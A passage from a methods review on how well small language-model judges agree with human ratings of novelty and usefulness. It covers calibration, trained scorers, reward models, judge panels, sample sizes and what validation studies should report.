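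The editor can't know which meaning to choose without evidence from the raters. Disagreement among judges is an easy way to find an ambiguous clause, but the researcher needs the raters' own instructions, or some of their scores, to decide what the clause should say. All five judges were closed models, but small open models would have the same problem, because the editor would still lack that evidence.

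### Checkable items and overall preferences

A judge can agree closely with people when it uses a rubric to check whether something specific is present. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-20B to check 664 rubric items against 100 solutions to mathematics problems. An item might be whether the solution multiplies two equations together and gets the right result. Its verdicts matched those of two of the researchers on 89.3% of the items (kappa 0.76). In a separate test, it judged each of ten solutions ten times, and its repeated verdicts agreed 98.3% of the time.

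GPT-OSS-20B is somewhat over the 14-billion-parameter limit for a small model, but a much smaller judge may also be able to do this. Xie and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B's verdicts to train another model, which averaged 72.5% on six mathematics tests. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, the average was 71.0%. Nobody compared Qwen3-4B's verdicts with people's, so the score is only indirect evidence of their accuracy.

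Agreement was much lower when judges chose which of two research plans was better overall. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), three machine learning experts compared two plans for each of 100 research goals. The majority verdict of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 matched the experts' majority verdict 69% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30 (interval roughly 0.10 to 0.50). Individually, the three models had kappas of 0.44, 0.27 and 0.08, respectively.

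Turning such a judgement into yes-or-no items doesn't necessarily make it checkable. The experts and the models also marked whether each plan met each requirement on a list for its goal. The panel's kappa on these items was even lower, at 0.14 for one set of plans and 0.16 for the other.

Almost all of that disagreement came from the panel being stricter than the experts. For the first set, the published figures imply that the experts passed about 84% of the items and the panel about 30%. Even if the experts had passed every item that the panel passed, the two would have agreed on only 46% of items (30% passed by both and 16% failed by both), and kappa could not have exceeded 0.15. The panel's kappa was 0.14. The panel also failed 97% of the items that the experts failed.

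The experts generally passed a requirement if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. Under their usual grading prompt, the models must fail a requirement if that part of the plan breaks any of seven general guidelines, for example by being vague or poorly justified. A likely explanation for the disagreement is that the experts and models applied different standards. A mathematics rubric item leaves less room for this, because a solution usually either contains the step or doesn't.

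In early experiments, Goel and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B were poor, lenient judges. They made a larger open judge, Qwen3-30B, stricter by telling it to list a plan's weaknesses first, which also brought its scores closer to Claude Sonnet 4's. But Claude Sonnet 4 was far stricter than the experts, so this change may have moved Qwen3-30B's scores away from theirs.

### When a rubric helps a small judge

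A rubric is most likely to help a small judge when it supplies information that the human raters had and the judge lacked, such as which ideas already exist, who would use the new idea, or how good an idea must be to score a 4. If the raters never settled on a meaning for "useful", more detail will only make the judge apply one meaning consistently. Its scores may then agree better with another model's, but there is no reason to expect them to agree better with people's.

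A sensible first prompt for judging novelty and usefulness defines each quality, describes each score in a line and includes three examples that the intended raters have already scored. The model should judge each quality in a separate call. Yes-or-no checks are worth adding for facts, such as whether a measure is on the list, but not for judgments, such as whether an idea is surprising. The model and the human raters should use the same definitions, score descriptions and rule for partial success. After each change to the wording, the model's scores should be compared again with human scores on ideas that aren't used as examples, because a single sentence about reviewers changed more than half of GPT-5.4's verdicts on some pairs of research ideas.

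## Correcting and checking a small judge with human ratings

A researcher who has collected human ratings to test a prompt can also use them to correct the judge's scores. About a hundred rated ideas are enough to fix scores that are too high or too close together. If the judge puts ideas in the wrong order, the researcher needs a better judge or far more ratings.

### What a linear correction can repair

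A linear correction replaces each judge score $j$ with

$$j' = a + b\,j$$

where $a$ shifts all the scores and $b$ stretches or squeezes them. The researcher works out both numbers from ideas that people have also rated. Suppose two judges score three ideas. Their scores have the same average and spread, so the correction $4j - 11$ matches both sets to the average and spread of the human scores.

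| Idea | Human mean | Judge X | Judge X, corrected | Judge Y | Judge Y, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.0 | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 3.0 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 4.0 | 5 | 4.0 | 5 |

Judge X's corrected scores equal the human scores. Judge Y's corrected scores have the right average and spread, but A still scores higher than B. Judge Y's average error grows from 1.17 to 1.33 points because stretching the scores also enlarges its errors. For both judges, the correlation with the human scores stays the same, as it would for any positive $b$.

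Ordinary regression instead chooses $a$ and $b$ to make the squared errors as small as possible, which gives

$$b = r\,\frac{s_h}{s_j}$$

where $s_h$ and $s_j$ are the standard deviations of the human and judge scores. A weak judge then gets a narrow range. Suppose human scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge correlates with them at 0.40. If the scores are roughly normal, people give 4 or more to 16% of the ideas, but fewer than 1% of the regression-corrected scores reach 4. Matching the spread would let 16% through, but people would have given only about a third of those ideas a 4 or more. Neither method makes a weak judge reliable at a cut-off.

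A correction helps most when the judge ranks items well but exaggerates the differences between them. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares the scores that one person and an LLM judge gave to 20 pairs of code samples. Each pair contained a raw reconstruction of a program's source code and a version that a language model had cleaned up. The two sets of scores for overall usefulness correlated at 0.77, but the judge's gap between raw and cleaned-up code was 2.8 times as large as the person's. A researcher who trusts the human scores can scale down the judge's gap to match, though one person's scores aren't enough to show whether the judge overstated the gap or the person understated it.

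A linear correction of the judge's scores is often enough. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that with 100 rated texts, one reproduced the distribution of the target scores about twice as well as a more flexible neural-network method. But a linear correction can't fix scores that flatten out towards both ends of the scale, even with more ratings. Isotonic regression can fix them because it fits a curve that may bend but never falls. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) cites a study in which isotonic regression matched the distribution of human labels best. Neither correction can reverse the order of two ideas, and a judge could match the human distribution perfectly while ranking ideas at random.

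Applying one correction to all the texts also leaves any bias toward one group in place. In Domanti and colleagues' data on Alternative Uses answers, the trained scorer OCSAI rated the originality of students' answers about 0.6 points higher than human raters did, and that of ChatGPT-4o's answers about 0.9 points higher. Subtracting 0.6 from every score would leave ChatGPT-4o's answers about 0.3 points too high. To correct both groups, the researcher would need human ratings of each and a separate value of $a$ for each.

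### Training a small model on readers' choices

Training on human preferences can change how a model ranks texts. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) contains 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum. Two people wrote the stories in each pair from the same prompt, and the label marks the story that got more upvotes. The table shows how often each model picked that story.

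| Model | Parameters (billions) | Trained on LitBench | Agreement with readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not published | no | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | not published | no | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | no | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | no | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | no | 58% |
| Llama, scoring each story separately | 8 | yes | 78% |
| Qwen, choosing between the two | 7 | yes | 78% |

The trained Llama is a Bradley–Terry reward model. It gives each story a score $s$, and the probability that readers prefer story 1 to story 2 is

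$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}$$

Training adjusts the model to make the readers' actual choices as probable as possible.

The choice of pairs mattered more than their number. Fein and colleagues used only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later, so that its lead couldn't come from having had more time to collect votes. They also balanced the pairs so that the longer story won no more often than the shorter one. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on less carefully selected sets of 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs, its accuracy levelled off at 65% to 70%. Without the length balancing, the model was strongly biased toward longer stories.

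The trained model was less accurate on other kinds of writing. On five other sets of comparisons, largely of machine-written or edited text, its accuracy was 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the rest, where guessing would get 50%. In another test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and crowdworkers compared the stories that the trained Llama had scored highest and lowest for each prompt. They preferred the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time. Fein and colleagues see this as support for the model, but the margin is small for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64 stories, even allowing for differences in taste.

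Upvotes measure popularity, so these results don't show that a small model can learn to judge novelty or usefulness. Bao and colleagues provide better evidence for novelty. After they trained Qwen3-14B on scientists' ratings, it picked the more novel hypothesis in 62% to 63% of pairs. Both projects used thousands of human judgements, far more than most researchers can collect.

A small model trained as a general-purpose judge is not a substitute for human ratings. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) compared two such models with three human annotators on 200 stories, using four qualities from narrative theory. The average correlation with the annotators' median was 0.25 for Selene-1-mini-8B, 0.30 for M-Prometheus-14B, and 0.44 for Gemini 3 Flash, which has no special training as a judge.

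### Trained originality scorers on new answers

Researchers using the Alternative Uses Task can choose from models already trained on it. Domanti and colleagues describe the two best known, OCSAI and CLAUS. OCSAI was originally a version of the closed model GPT-3 trained on 27,217 answers from nine datasets. CLAUS is a version of the openly released XLM-RoBERTa trained on 136,621 answers in 12 languages. CLAUS scores how "surprising, creative, unexpected, or interesting" a use is, and neither model rates usefulness separately.

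In earlier tests, OCSAI's correlation with human ratings was 0.81 at best, compared with 0.20 for semantic distance. OCSAI did worse on new data in Domanti and colleagues' study, where the correlation was 0.59 even for the students' answers alone. On German answers, OCSAI agreed with human ratings more closely than GPT-4 did, followed by CLAUS and then semantic distance.

OCSAI also gave 60% of the Italian answers a score of exactly 3.0, which makes them hard to rank. A prompted small judge with probability-weighted scores might separate more of them, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same answers.

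Alternative Uses scorers probably won't work well on longer ideas. The platform that hosts CLAUS offers separate trained models for short stories, scientific thinking and design problems, which suggests that its developers don't expect one scorer to work for every task. CLAUS is free to use online, so it is worth trying on short answers about common objects before building a judge. There is little reason to expect it to help with business or research ideas.

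### Reading a novelty score from inside the model

*Think-Probe-Respond* uses human ratings in another way, to correct the habit of giving almost every research idea a middling novelty score. It has three steps:

1. The model compares the idea with related papers and reasons about its novelty. The prompt describes the five levels of novelty in words, without numbers.
2. At the last token of the reasoning, the software copies the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers that the model has computed at that point. A simple classifier, trained on hidden states for ideas with known human scores, predicts the level of novelty.
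3. The software adds the description of that level to the text, and the model writes a justification for it.

Nine open models, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, used this method on RINoBench. It beat the best alternative for each model by an average of 22.3%, measured by macro-F1. The alternatives included rated examples and further training of the model itself. These are the results for the small open models:

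| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 20.0 |

The gain is less impressive given that guessing scores 18.5 on this benchmark. The nine models averaged 22.3 with the new method, so the alternatives must have averaged about 18, no better than chance. The method also didn't reduce the average error, which stayed at about one point.

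Choosing where to read the hidden state may have inflated the result. The researchers justify using the last token by comparing it with earlier positions on the test ideas. Reading the hidden state at the start of the reasoning, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, gave an average macro-F1 of only 18.8 to 20.0. Testing the choice on new ideas would show how much of the advantage is luck.

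The method runs on a small open model without changing its weights, and the classifier trains on an ordinary processor, but the software must have access to the model's hidden states. The written justifications can be unreliable. About four in ten of the points that Gemma 3 4B made had no support in the idea or the papers, compared with under 8% for Qwen3 4B. The classifier also needs far more human scores than a linear correction does; RINoBench has about 1,100 ideas outside the test set.

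### Panels of small judges

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge, at less than a seventh of the cost. How much a panel helps depends on how many mistakes its members share. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, averaging them reduces noise as much as averaging this many independent judges:

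$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

As the panel grows, the effective number of independent judges approaches $1/\bar\rho$. With an error correlation of 0.2, a hundred judges are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested a panel of ten judges, made by giving each of five open models two different prompts for choosing the better of two chatbot answers. The models had at most 9 billion parameters. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so the panel provided as much evidence as $10/(1 + 9 \times 0.206) = 3.5$ independent judges. On 400 pairs of answers, the five models using the direct comparison prompt were right 66% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 70.5% of the time. Three of the strongest closed models averaged 92% individually, so a better judge would have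 helped far more than a panel.

A panel can also do worse than its best member. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine mostly large models judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one implies the other. The panel was equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. On one dataset, its majority vote was right 77.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone. A researcher with human ratings can use them to find the best judge, which may help more than adding judges.

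The evidence on small panels and human quality ratings is somewhat more encouraging. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) tested panels on 1,000 chatbot answers that trained people had rated for helpfulness and four other qualities. The error fell as the panel grew from one judge to three, then levelled off. Three judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. A panel of three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters had a smaller error than the single-model trend predicts for one model of the same total size. A panel of 4-, 8- and 9-billion-parameter models only matched the trend.

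Small judges also fail in ways that can badly distort an average. On one multilingual dataset, a third of Gemma 4B's replies were unreadable, and the software recorded them as zeros. A researcher should discard such replies, or take the median of the panel's scores so that one outlier has little effect.

For scores, a similar formula predicts how closely a panel's average will follow human ratings. If each of $k$ judges correlates with people at $r$ and with the other judges at $c$, and their scores have equal spread, the average correlates with people at

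$$r_k = r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)c}}$$

The scores of Tiwari's two small judges correlated with human ratings at 0.28 and 0.34, and with each other at 0.53. Averaging the two judges' scores would therefore give a correlation with human ratings of about 0.35, hardly better than Qwen2.5-7B alone.

Tests on creative qualities show similarly small gains. In Modarres and colleagues' study of short Persian texts, a majority vote of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 correlated with five human raters at 0.41 on originality and 0.31 on overall creativity. The seven individual judges averaged 0.40 and 0.27. When the three models debated their scores, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.37. They conclude that neither method beats the best single judge for each quality. That is a hard standard, because they identified the best judge from the same human ratings. A majority vote on a three-point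 scale also loses detail that an average would keep.

Averaging the scores of a panel changes little when the judges already agree on novelty. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), five judges, four of them GPT models, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65 on the novelty of 950 responses. Any two judges preferred opposite responses in at most 6% of comparisons. These figures compare the judges only with each other, not with human raters, so the judges could share the same mistaken idea of novelty. There seems to be no test of a panel of only small models against human raters on either novelty or usefulness.

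### What 100 rated ideas can show

Suppose three people and a small judge rate the same 100 ideas for novelty, and the judge's scores correlate with the human average at $r$ = 0.40. To find the margin of error, the researcher converts $r$ to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = 0.424 \qquad\qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}} = 0.102$$

The 95% limits for $z$ are 0.424 ± 1.96 × 0.102, or 0.225 and 0.623, which convert back to correlations of 0.22 and 0.55. A judge with a correlation of 0.22 is barely useful, while one with 0.55 does as well as GPT-4 did on German Alternative Uses answers. With 400 ideas, the interval would narrow to 0.31 to 0.48.

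Published validations are often small. Shen and colleagues checked their novelty judge on 98 research ideas. They describe its correlation with experts as comparable to that of another automated reviewer, whose correlation with human ratings was 0.42. A sample of 98 is too small to reliably distinguish a judge with a true correlation of 0.30 from one with 0.50.

The interval is also too optimistic if the researcher used the same 100 ideas to choose the prompt. If ten prompts each had a true correlation of 0.40, their measured correlations would differ by chance, and the highest would be as much as 0.53 on average. The researcher should choose the prompt on one set of ideas and report the correlation on another.

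A judge with a correlation of 0.40 can still compare the averages of large groups of ideas, because most of its errors cancel out. To detect the same difference as the human panel, it needs about $1/r^2$ times as many ideas, which is 6.25 times as many here, or about 21 times as many if the true correlation is 0.22. This may be practical when each score costs almost nothing. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that model ratings correlate highly with human ones when they rank story-writing systems, but only weakly to moderately for individual stories.

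This calculation assumes that the judge treats both groups alike. If it favours machine-written ideas, scoring more ideas only makes the wrong answer look more certain, so the human ratings must cover both groups. If the differences between judge and human scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, human ratings of 50 ideas from each group give an estimate of the judge's bias towards one group with a margin of error of about 0.4 points. The researcher then can't rely on the judge to detect differences between the groups much smaller than that.

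Choosing the single best idea is much harder. If the scores are roughly normal and the true correlation is 0.40, the idea the judge scores highest out of 100 has about a 7% chance of being the one people rate highest. It has a 38% chance of being in their top ten and a 14% chance of being below average. It is safer to use the judge to discard the lower-scoring half and have people rate the rest. The best idea would remain about 86% of the time, and people would have half as many ideas to rate.

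### What a study should report

Readers can judge such a result only if they know how the researcher got it. The exact prompt matters because even a paraphrase can change the ranking. When Modarres and colleagues reworded the originality question for DeepSeek-V3, its new scores correlated at only 0.64 with its old ones. The table shows what a study should report, with invented details for a model that judges ideas for reducing food waste in school canteens.

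| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Qwen3-8B, with the download date and any compression of the weights |
| Prompt | Full text, and the number of versions tried |
| Scale and scoring method | 1 to 5 with a label for every point, probability-weighted, no written reasoning |
| Human raters | Three canteen managers, working separately with the same rubric as the judge |
| Ideas rated | 100, drawn at random, half by people and half by a model |
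| Human–human agreement | Single-rater reliability of 0.30 for novelty and 0.20 for usefulness |
| Judge–human agreement, novelty | $r$ = 0.40 (0.22 to 0.55), bias +0.6 points |
| Judge–human agreement, usefulness | $r$ = 0.25 (0.06 to 0.43), bias +0.9 points |
| Differences between groups | Bias for human and machine ideas, separately for each quality |
| Failures | Number of unreadable replies, and what the researcher did with them |

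Reporting novelty and usefulness separately matters because an average can hide a failure on one of them. In this example, the average correlation of 0.33 would hide that the judge may be almost unable to rate usefulness. The human ceilings are 0.75 for novelty and 0.65 for usefulness, so noise in the human ratings explains only a small part of the difference between the judge's results on the two qualities. *Breaking Homogeneity* is a good example to follow because it reports each quality separately and treats its judge's scores as "noisy ordinal indicators" rather than replacements for human ratings.
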